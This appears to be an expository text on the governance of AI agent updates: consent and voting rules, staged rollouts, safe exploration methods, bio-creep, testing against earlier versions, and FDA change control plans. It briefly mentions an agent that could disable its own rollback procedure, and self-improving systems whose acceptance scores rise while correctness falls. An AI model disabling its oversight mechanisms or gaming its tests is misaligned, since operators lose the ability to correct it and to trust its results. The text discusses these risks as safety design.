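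Users might agree on a procedure for approving updates when they sign up, before they know how any particular update will affect them. They then only need to expect to gain on average, which is the ex ante condition and is easier to meet. But they may want to change the procedure once they know more. Holmstrom and Myerson show that people can unanimously reject a decision rule that is efficient given what they can be induced to reveal.

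The following example shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben share an agent, and the operator can install version A, B or C. Each of them is a light or a heavy user with equal probability, and neither knows which the other is. The numbers give their gains over the old version:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, if a light user | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ana, if a heavy user | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Ben, if a light user | 4 | 2 | 1 |
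| Ben, if a heavy user | 0 | 5 | −6 |

Ana and Ben have agreed to report whether they are heavy or light users and to let the operator install the version with the largest total gain. That version is B whenever Ben is a heavy user, A if both are light users, and C if Ben is a light user and Ana is a heavy one. Each of them does best by reporting honestly, and neither is ever worse off than under the old version.

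Suppose someone proposes dropping the rule and installing A. If Ana is a light user, she expects (3 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2.5 from the rule and 3 from A, so she agrees. If Ben is a light user, he expects (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5 from the rule and 4 from A, so he agrees too. If both are light users, they unanimously reject the rule.

That does no harm by itself, since the rule would also have chosen A. Harm can arise when Ana is a heavy user and opposes the proposal, because her opposition reveals what kind of user she is. If Ben is a light user, he then knows that reporting this honestly will lead to C, which is worth 1 to him. He can claim to be a heavy user and get B, which is worth 2. If he does, Ana gains 4 instead of 10, and the total falls from 11 to 6. A secret ballot wouldn't prevent this, because Ben knows his own vote.

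Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it withstands such unanimous rejection, and prove that efficient durable rules exist. Crawford's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (1985) examines how the problem depends on when people commit to a rule. An operator that asks users to approve a procedure should therefore check how those users will behave if someone proposes to replace it.

### What a refusal reveals

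A refusal can also change how other people treat the person who refuses. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) studies a vote that must be unanimous, on a proposal from an outsider with no private information. If anyone refuses, the parties go back to dealing with one another as before, but they may have learned something from the refusal, so the value of going back depends on what they infer.

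This can make agreement harder. In one of their examples, firms propose a cartel in which only the firm with the lowest costs produces and all share the revenue. Firms with low costs gain least from joining. If one firm refuses, the others may conclude that its costs are low, expect it to produce a lot, and cut their own output. Refusing is then more profitable than it would be if the others drew no conclusion, and this may be enough to prevent the cartel.

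It can also make agreement easier. Suppose a buyer and a seller can go to costly arbitration if they can't agree on a proposal. A seller who refuses the proposal may seem to value the object highly. The buyer then expects to gain less from arbitration and is less willing to pay for it, so the seller does worse by refusing.

An update can get unanimous consent this way and still leave someone worse off. Suppose sellers in an online marketplace each get 8 because buyers can't tell reliable sellers from unreliable ones. An update would let buyers' agents check delivery records, which would give reliable sellers 10 and unreliable ones 5. If buyers assume that any seller who refuses is unreliable, refusing is worth only 4, so the unreliable sellers accept the update and end up with 3 less than before. Arguably they had no right to profit from the buyers' ignorance, which is a reason to adjust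 their baseline, but the same thing could happen to a user who refuses an update to protect her medical data and whose insurer then assumes she is hiding a health problem. Keeping refusals confidential reduces the problem if others can't tell from an agent's behaviour which version it is running.

### Majority rule with a veto

People may also be unsure whether an update would benefit them, in which case a vote has to pool what they know as well as protect those who would lose. Under ordinary unanimity, each voter can only accept or block a reform. Bouton and colleagues instead let each voter consent, dissent or veto, and the group adopts the reform if a majority consents and nobody vetoes it.

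In their example, three people decide on a reform that is equally likely to be good for all of them or bad for all of them. They could be the heads of three hospital departments who share an agent and each try out an update. Each trial gives the right answer two times in three, and the heads consider adopting a bad update and rejecting a good one equally bad. They should therefore adopt the update if at least two trials go well.

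Unanimity makes it hard for them to do so. A head whose trial went badly knows that her vote matters only if both of the others accept, which suggests that their trials went well. She is therefore reluctant to block the update on the strength of her own result. In equilibrium, she accepts it about 32% of the time. With the veto rule, she can simply dissent and leave the decision to the majority:

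| Rule | Adopts a good update | Adopts a bad update | Right decision overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 46% | 16% | 65% |
| Majority with a veto | 74% | 26% | 74% |

The veto rule is as accurate as any rule can be with three such trials. Unanimity is about 88% as accurate, which matches the figure Bouton and colleagues give.

Suppose the update would harm one of the heads whether or not it is good for the others. She would veto it under either rule, so both protect her equally. Bouton and colleagues conclude that nobody does worse under the veto rule than under unanimity, even once all the voters know their own preferences and trial results. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, also compares the veto rule with majority rule, which would let the other two heads outvote her. An operator could introduce the veto rule by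 allowing abstentions in a vote that otherwise requires unanimity, and requiring more votes in favour than abstentions.

The veto rule adopts more bad updates, 26% compared with 16%. This is a drawback for an operator whose first concern is to avoid harm, but raising the quorum for consent can remedy it. If all the voters without a private reason to object agree on how to weigh adopting a bad update against rejecting a good one, some quorum always leads them to the best decision.

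The veto rule does not always improve on unanimity. It has a second equilibrium in which people vote just as they would under unanimity, although Bouton and colleagues consider it less plausible. If a bad trial is much more informative than a good one, voters will veto after a bad trial, and the two rules give the same result. Voters also need the extra option less if they can talk honestly beforehand.

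Unanimity may also have an advantage when the operator decides how much compensation to offer. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* finds that voters under unanimity reject low offers more often than they should, which can force the proposer to offer more than under majority rule. This holds as long as the proposer wouldn't do too badly without an agreement. In a laboratory experiment by Fischer and Nicklisch (2006), people contributed most to a shared project when it needed unanimous approval, but they also rejected too many projects under that rule.

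If every user had a veto, someone among thousands would almost always use it, so a small board with one representative for each affected group is more practical. The board can also include people who don't use the agent, such as patients who phone the clinic. If each of nine members independently has a 1% chance of opposing an update whatever its merits, the chance that none does is about 91%. But a representative can only judge what is good for her group as a whole, so the board's approval isn't evidence that the update is good for every member of a group.

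## Releasing an update in stages and repeating the process

Tests and logs can't show everything an update will do, so someone has to use the new version before the operator knows all its effects. These first users bear the risk, while later users get most of the benefit from what the operator learns.

### Fiduciary Bandits

Bahar and colleagues study how much of this risk a system may expose each user to. In their model, users arrive one at a time, and the system recommends one of several options to each. Each option is worth the same to everyone, so one trial reveals its value. The default is the option users would choose on their own.

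The ex ante rule requires each user's expected reward, given what the system knows at the time, to be at least that of the default. In the example from the first section, the default is worth 8 and the two untried options are worth 10 and 5 on average. Under this rule, a system that chooses between the untried options must pick the first with a probability of at least 0.6. The stricter ex post rule never allows the second option.

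The order of the trials matters. If the system tries the first option and it turns out to be worth 8 or less, the ex ante rule no longer allows it to try the second, because no option is good enough to combine with it. If the system tries the second option first, it can still try the other one afterwards. It should therefore give the second option the highest probability the rule allows, 0.4.

A good discovery can also make further trials possible. Suppose the first option turns out to be worth 9. The second could still be better, because its value can be as high as 10. The system may recommend the second option to the next user with probability 1/4 and the first otherwise, because her expected value is then 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 9 = 8, which is no less than the default. But the system could have given her 9 for certain.

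Bahar and colleagues describe a mechanism that finds the best order of trials, makes every worthwhile trial that the ex ante rule allows, and then recommends the best option it found to everyone else. With K options, whole-number values from 0 to H and n users, its average reward falls short of the best possible under this rule by at most an amount proportional to KH²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A second version works even if users can ignore recommendations. It picks one user at random from each block to try something new, so following the recommendation is still each user's best choice.

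Both rules leave later users worse off on average than if the system could try everything. Suppose one option in the example is equally likely to have any whole-number value from 0 to 20, and another any whole-number value from 0 to 10. Later users would then get about 11.84 on average if the system could try everything, compared with 11.77 under the ex ante rule and 11.71 under the ex post rule.

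The loss in average reward can be much larger. With 30 options and values from 0 to 30, an unrestricted system achieves at least 19 times the average reward possible under the ex ante rule in some worst cases. In others, the ex ante rule allows at least six times as much average reward as the ex post rule. But if all values in a range are equally likely for the other options and the default is only slightly better in advance, the ex ante rule reduces the average reward by at most an eighth.

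An operator can't apply these rules as neatly to an update, because results vary between runs and users want different things. A version may be better than the default on average but worse for people who use the agent while driving. The operator would have to estimate the expected reward separately for each group it can identify.

### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

Another approach is to keep everyone on the old version until the logs show that the new one is better. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, developed such a method for tasks like ranking search results. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm trains a new policy on the deployed policy's logs and estimates both policies' rewards. It releases the new policy only when

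lower bound on the new policy's reward ≥ upper bound on the deployed policy's reward.

The new policy then shows people rankings that the old one might never have tried, and their clicks provide data for the next version.

This rule allows no margin for loss, so an update can lower the average reward only if one of the bounds is wrong. If each bound has a 5% risk of error, the chance of releasing a worse policy at any given time is at most 10%. The guarantee doesn't cover every user, only the average reward.

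Jagerman and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated clicks on three collections of search data, and it never performed worse than the starting policy. When the simulated users clicked almost at random, the algorithm never released a new policy on two of the collections, although less cautious methods found improvements there. On the third, a less cautious method initially performed worse than the starting policy.

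The experiments also included a version that compares the two estimates without bounds, which is close to common industry practice. It has no safety guarantee, but it was safe in every test and often improved sooner. After sorting 10,000 newsgroup messages by topic, it had labelled about 1,940 more correctly than the starting policy would have, compared with about 1,080 more for the version with bounds.

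### How far a new policy may depart from the old one

The choice doesn't have to be between the old policy and the new one. Prinster and colleagues construct a policy between the two by limiting how much more often the agent may take each action than before. The intermediate policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

min(π(a), β × π₀(a)),

where π₀ is the old policy, π is the new one and β is the limit.

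Take the shopping agent from earlier, whose old policy asks a question first 30% of the time and whose new policy would ask 70% of the time. Suppose users abandon 2% of requests when the agent orders at once and 10% when it asks:

| β | Agent asks first | Requests users abandon |
|---|---|---|
| 3/7 or less | 30% (old policy) | 4.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 7/3 or more | 70% (new policy) | 7.6% |

If the operator will accept an abandonment rate of up to 6%, the highest suitable β is 1.

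The operator has to estimate these rates from the old policy's records. The method starts with a low β and raises it gradually. At each step, it reweights the records to represent the intermediate policy, adds an imaginary record with the worst possible outcome, and checks whether the estimated harm is within the limit. It stops at the first failure and uses the last β that passed. If it instead tested every β and chose the highest one that passed, it would tend to pick a policy whose risk was underestimated by chance.

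Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the operator's limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much replacing one record can change β, in relative terms. With α = 0.06, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 6.9%. The proof assumes that the old policy is itself within the limit and that the method uses exact weights, which the experiments only approximate.

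In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols as a stand-in for designing molecules. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for valid sequences. The method kept violations under control. A moderate limit produced slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

The guarantee holds only on average, over users and over the records the operator might have collected, and only if the mix of requests stays the same. The limit may also allow more harm than the old version caused, as the 6% limit does here. If the operator promised not to raise abandonment above 4.4%, the shopping agent would have to keep its old policy, because asking more often always raises abandonment.

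### Choosing the stages

A simpler method is to give the new version to a few users, check the results and then add more. Consider an operator with 10,000 users who each give the agent ten tasks a week:

| Users on the new version | Tasks per week | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing in a week | Weekly cases of a fault affecting 1 task in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | About 1 in 330 | 5 |
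| 1,000 | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,300 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | About 1 in 33,000 | 500 |

If the operator needs a week to notice the fault in the last column, starting with 100 users limits the damage to about five cases instead of 500. But a fault that affects one task in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first week, so the operator has to keep monitoring after the full release. Each stage should also last longer than the harm takes to appear, which may be a month for a missed rent payment.

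The order in which groups join the trial determines who bears the risk. Staff can go first, but their experience may not be typical. Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, for example, didn't at first reproduce the problems its customers reported. Volunteers have agreed to the risk, but they may not be typical either.

Choosing the first users at random spreads the risk evenly and lets the operator compare them fairly with users still on the old version. If 1% of users go first in each of 20 updates, each user goes first 0.2 times on average when the choice is random, whereas the same users go first all 20 times if the operator always chooses the same 1%.

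The ex ante rule is a reason to leave out anyone whom earlier tests predict will be worse off. For example, the shopping agent's trial should include no drivers. But when there is little evidence about a small group, the operator could invite a few members and offer to compensate them for losses. If it leaves the group out of every early stage, it will learn about any harm only when the whole group gets the update.

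### When to stop

The operator should decide before the release which results will stop it, because bad results are tempting to explain away once the work is done. Some events, such as the new version sending one user's medical records to a stranger, justify stopping at once, without waiting for a statistically significant number of cases.

For more common losses, the operator has to correct for checking the results repeatedly. If two versions are equally good and the operator runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-positive rate after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A group sequential test keeps the overall rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each check, about 1% in this case.

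An operator may accept a few false alarms, since they only delay a good update. Wrongly deciding to continue a release is more serious. If the operator repeats a non-inferiority test until the new version passes, it will approve harmful updates more often than the test's stated error rate suggests.

### Rolling back an update

Rolling back means returning users to the old version, which requires a saved copy that can still read their files.

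Going back one version may not be enough. Pu and colleagues point out that changes can accumulate across versions and must remain open to correction or rollback. If an operator discovered a fault, such as the instruction to skip a security check, three versions after it first appeared, the operator would have to find the version that introduced it. The operator would also have to check the agent's stored notes, since an old version could repeat a newer version's mistakes after reading its notes. If an agent can change its own rollback procedure, an update could disable that procedure, so the operator should keep it outside the agent's permissions.

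A rollback can't undo every harm. It doesn't retrieve an e-mail or private data from the recipient, and it may not recover money paid to a fraudster. A patient who lost an appointment may already have waited another month. In the Replika experiments, people who imagined their companion turning cold reported mourning it even when they could return to the original.

The operator can reduce harm during the trial by restricting what the new version can do. For example, the operator can hold outgoing e-mails for ten minutes, ask users to approve payments, and keep copies of deleted files. These restrictions change what the trial measures, so the operator should remove them one at a time and monitor the results.

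A rollback is also an update, and it leaves some people worse off than they were under the new version. In the three-group example, returning everyone to the old version to protect group C would lower group A's success rate from 80% to 70%. If the operator can run both versions, it can return only group C to the old one. Otherwise, it should tell users at the start that the trial may end, so they don't organise their work around the new version too soon.

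### When small losses and errors add up

A procedure that is safe for one update can fail when an operator repeats it. Suppose each new version passes a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin against the previous version. After ten updates, the agent could be up to ten points worse than the original, even if every test result is correct.

Mistaken approvals also become more likely, as when an operator tests many candidates for a single update. With independent tests and a 5% error rate, the chance of approving at least one of 20 harmful updates is again 64%. If only five of the 20 are harmful, the chance is about 23%. Collecting more data for each test solves neither problem, because the operator chose the margin and the error rate. By contrast, guaranteed gains add up under an accumulation theorem like the one for agent harnesses.

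### Bio-creep

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examine whether the same decline can happen with medical software. They consider the risk higher for software because a company can change it quickly and easily. They also note that drug companies have sometimes changed products only to extend a patent or make comparison harder for competitors.

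In the simulations, a company keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic test. Each version is judged on its sensitivity, the share of ill people it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. A new version is acceptable if it is better on one measure and at most five percentage points worse on the other.

Feng and colleagues compare several approval policies. Two of them limit an error rate:

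- The first limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier.
- The second limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of new benchmarks, plus one. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark on both measures. A company can't inflate this number by switching back and forth between two similar versions. The policy also limits bad benchmarks in the same way.

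The first policy has an error budget, which in the simulations is an expected 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 periods. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. If the company proposes one version per period and the policy divides the budget evenly, each test can have an error rate of only about 1.3%. The second policy also replenishes the budget whenever it finds a new benchmark.

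Both policies compare a candidate with earlier versions, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. Like the intersection-union test, they need no correction for the number of comparisons, because a candidate has to pass all of them.

In one simulation, the proposals slowly got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures alternated. In another, the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten periods. The table shows the final specificity and sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs:

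| Approval policy | Slowly worsening proposals | Alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7%, 78.8% | 69.7%, 69.7% |
| Test against the latest version | 71.9%, 71.5% | 80.1%, 80.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.8%, 77.9% | 74.9%, 74.9% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 78.1%, 77.8% | 79.9%, 79.9% |
| Limit bad approvals per benchmark | 78.2%, 77.7% | 79.9%, 79.9% |

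In the first simulation, testing against the latest version led to a loss of about seven points on both measures. Testing against the first version prevented that loss, but in the second simulation it let the company give up much of its earlier improvement. The two policies that limit errors did well in both simulations.

However, these policies approve good updates more slowly. In a third simulation, the company retrained its software as data accumulated, and almost all its proposals were improvements. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% when the regulator approved everything, 84.0% when it tested against the latest version, and 82.5% when it limited the number of bad approvals. All three ended at about 95%, so the two stricter policies mainly delayed the improvement.

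Limiting errors in a moving window doesn't prevent them from accumulating over time. Over ten windows, the first policy could still make two bad approvals on average. If the window never ended, tests would use up the budget and the policy would eventually stop approving anything. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

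### Which earlier version to test against

Suppose an agent's first version completed 80% of tasks, the second 86% and the third, now deployed, 84.5%. The operator allows a loss of two points. Ignoring sampling error, the choice of comparison gives these results:

| New version's success rate | Against the first | Against the latest | Against all earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
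| 83% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 79% | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Of the three rules, only testing against all earlier versions keeps the agent within two points of its best past result. The deployed version always meets this standard, so the rule can still be met as the list of earlier versions grows.

Comparing each update with the first version can also protect groups. Feng and colleagues note that a regulator can measure accuracy separately for subgroups, and an operator could do this for group C. If C's success rate was 80% under the first version and the margin is one point, no later version that passes the test could lower the rate below 79%, barring test errors. Testing only against the latest version would let the rate fall to 79%, then 78%, and further over successive updates. Under either test, the success rates of individual members of C could still fall by more than the group's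 rate.

The operator has to keep old versions working so it can test updates against them. It needs only the best version if it uses a single measure, but the best version for each measure or group if there are several. If an earlier version gave some people an unfair advantage, the operator should adjust that baseline too, or the rule will preserve the advantage permanently.

### Reused tests and changing users

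Testing many versions on the same tasks makes some of them look better than they are. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true success rate of 80%, and the operator tests each on the same 1,000 tasks. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 82.4% on average. An operator that releases it will report an improvement that doesn't exist. The problem gets worse if developers study the results and adjust the next version to fit them. Pu and colleagues cite evidence from self-improving systems that acceptance scores can rise while correctness on an outside measure falls.

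Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each proposal only on data collected after the company has submitted it. Waiting for new data limits how often an operator can update. The non-inferiority test described earlier, with a two-point margin, needs about 16,000 tasks, so a group that produces 4,000 tasks a month could support one such test every four months.

Changes in who uses the agent can also hide a decline. Suppose half of all tasks are simple and half are difficult when the operator releases the first version. Two years later, 80% are simple:

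| | Simple tasks | Difficult tasks | Average at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Latest version | 78% | 38% | 70% |

The average has risen by ten points even though the latest version is worse at both kinds of task. To avoid being misled by the average, the operator can run both versions on today's tasks or compare them separately on each kind of task.

Averages can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. If an update drives away most of group C, later tests will include few of its members and may show no loss. The operator should keep a list of the user groups it had at the start and find out why people in each group stopped using the agent.

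Even the policies that limit errors can fail when the environment changes. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, proposals were worse than the current version on average but looked better at certain times. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals ended with a specificity and sensitivity of about 63%, compared with about 77% if the original software had been left unchanged. When conditions changed but the proposals were always worse, the policy rarely made a mistake.

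### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a working system for approving a series of updates in advance. The maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without submitting a new application for each. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should have three parts:

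1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The methods for developing, validating and implementing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

The FDA's guidance on AI for medical devices also covers labelling and quality systems, and some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens says the guidance is not legally binding.

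Operators of other agents could use the same format. A plan for the appointment agent might allow it to learn new booking websites but not to make payments. It would list the earlier versions that each update must match, the groups to test separately, the allowed loss and the conditions for a rollback. Any change outside the plan would need new approval from the people it affects or their representatives. Users would know the rules in advance, though accepting a plan wouldn't mean agreeing to every loss it permits.

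Changes are harder to list in advance for agents that run on language models. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that such devices can change when their prompts, safeguards or underlying model change. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. More of the evidence would then come from early users' experience. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may also need to monitor the underlying model, which another company may control. The discussion paper sets no policy, and the FDA invited comments until 19 October 2026.

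An operator that plans updates in advance also has to decide how many to release. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, choose a schedule that maximises average performance while limiting the expected number of updates that make it worse. Suppose an operator trains a new version every month for four months, with expected success rates of 70%, 76%, 79% and 80%. It starts with the first version and estimates the chance that each possible switch is a mistake:

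| Months with an update | Expected number of harmful updates | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.75 | 76.25% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 | 76% |
| 2 and 4 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 75.5% |
| 3 only | 0.05 | 74.5% |

If the operator allows at most 0.3 expected harmful updates, it should update in months 2 and 4. Skipping month 3 makes the switch in month 4 safer, because the month 4 version is more likely to improve on the month 2 version than on the month 3 version. The risks of the individual updates can be added together even if the mistakes are related. For longer schedules, the method uses dynamic programming, which builds the best schedule from the best shorter ones.

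Zhou and colleagues also analyse a model in which performance follows a random path with an upward trend. The best waiting time is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the rate of improvement with its variability. If that ratio doubles, the operator can update about four times as often. Halving the allowed number of harmful updates lengthens each wait by a roughly fixed amount, so the drawback of a stricter limit becomes relatively small over a long period. In experiments on simulated data and records from a large stroke trial, the schedules performed better than updates at regular intervals under the same estimated limit.

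The method needs records of similar training runs to estimate the risks, and errors in these estimates can make a schedule exceed its limit. It also assumes that the population stays the same and that new versions improve on average. It counts an update as harmful only if average performance falls, even slightly, so an update that raises the average while harming group C does not count toward the limit.
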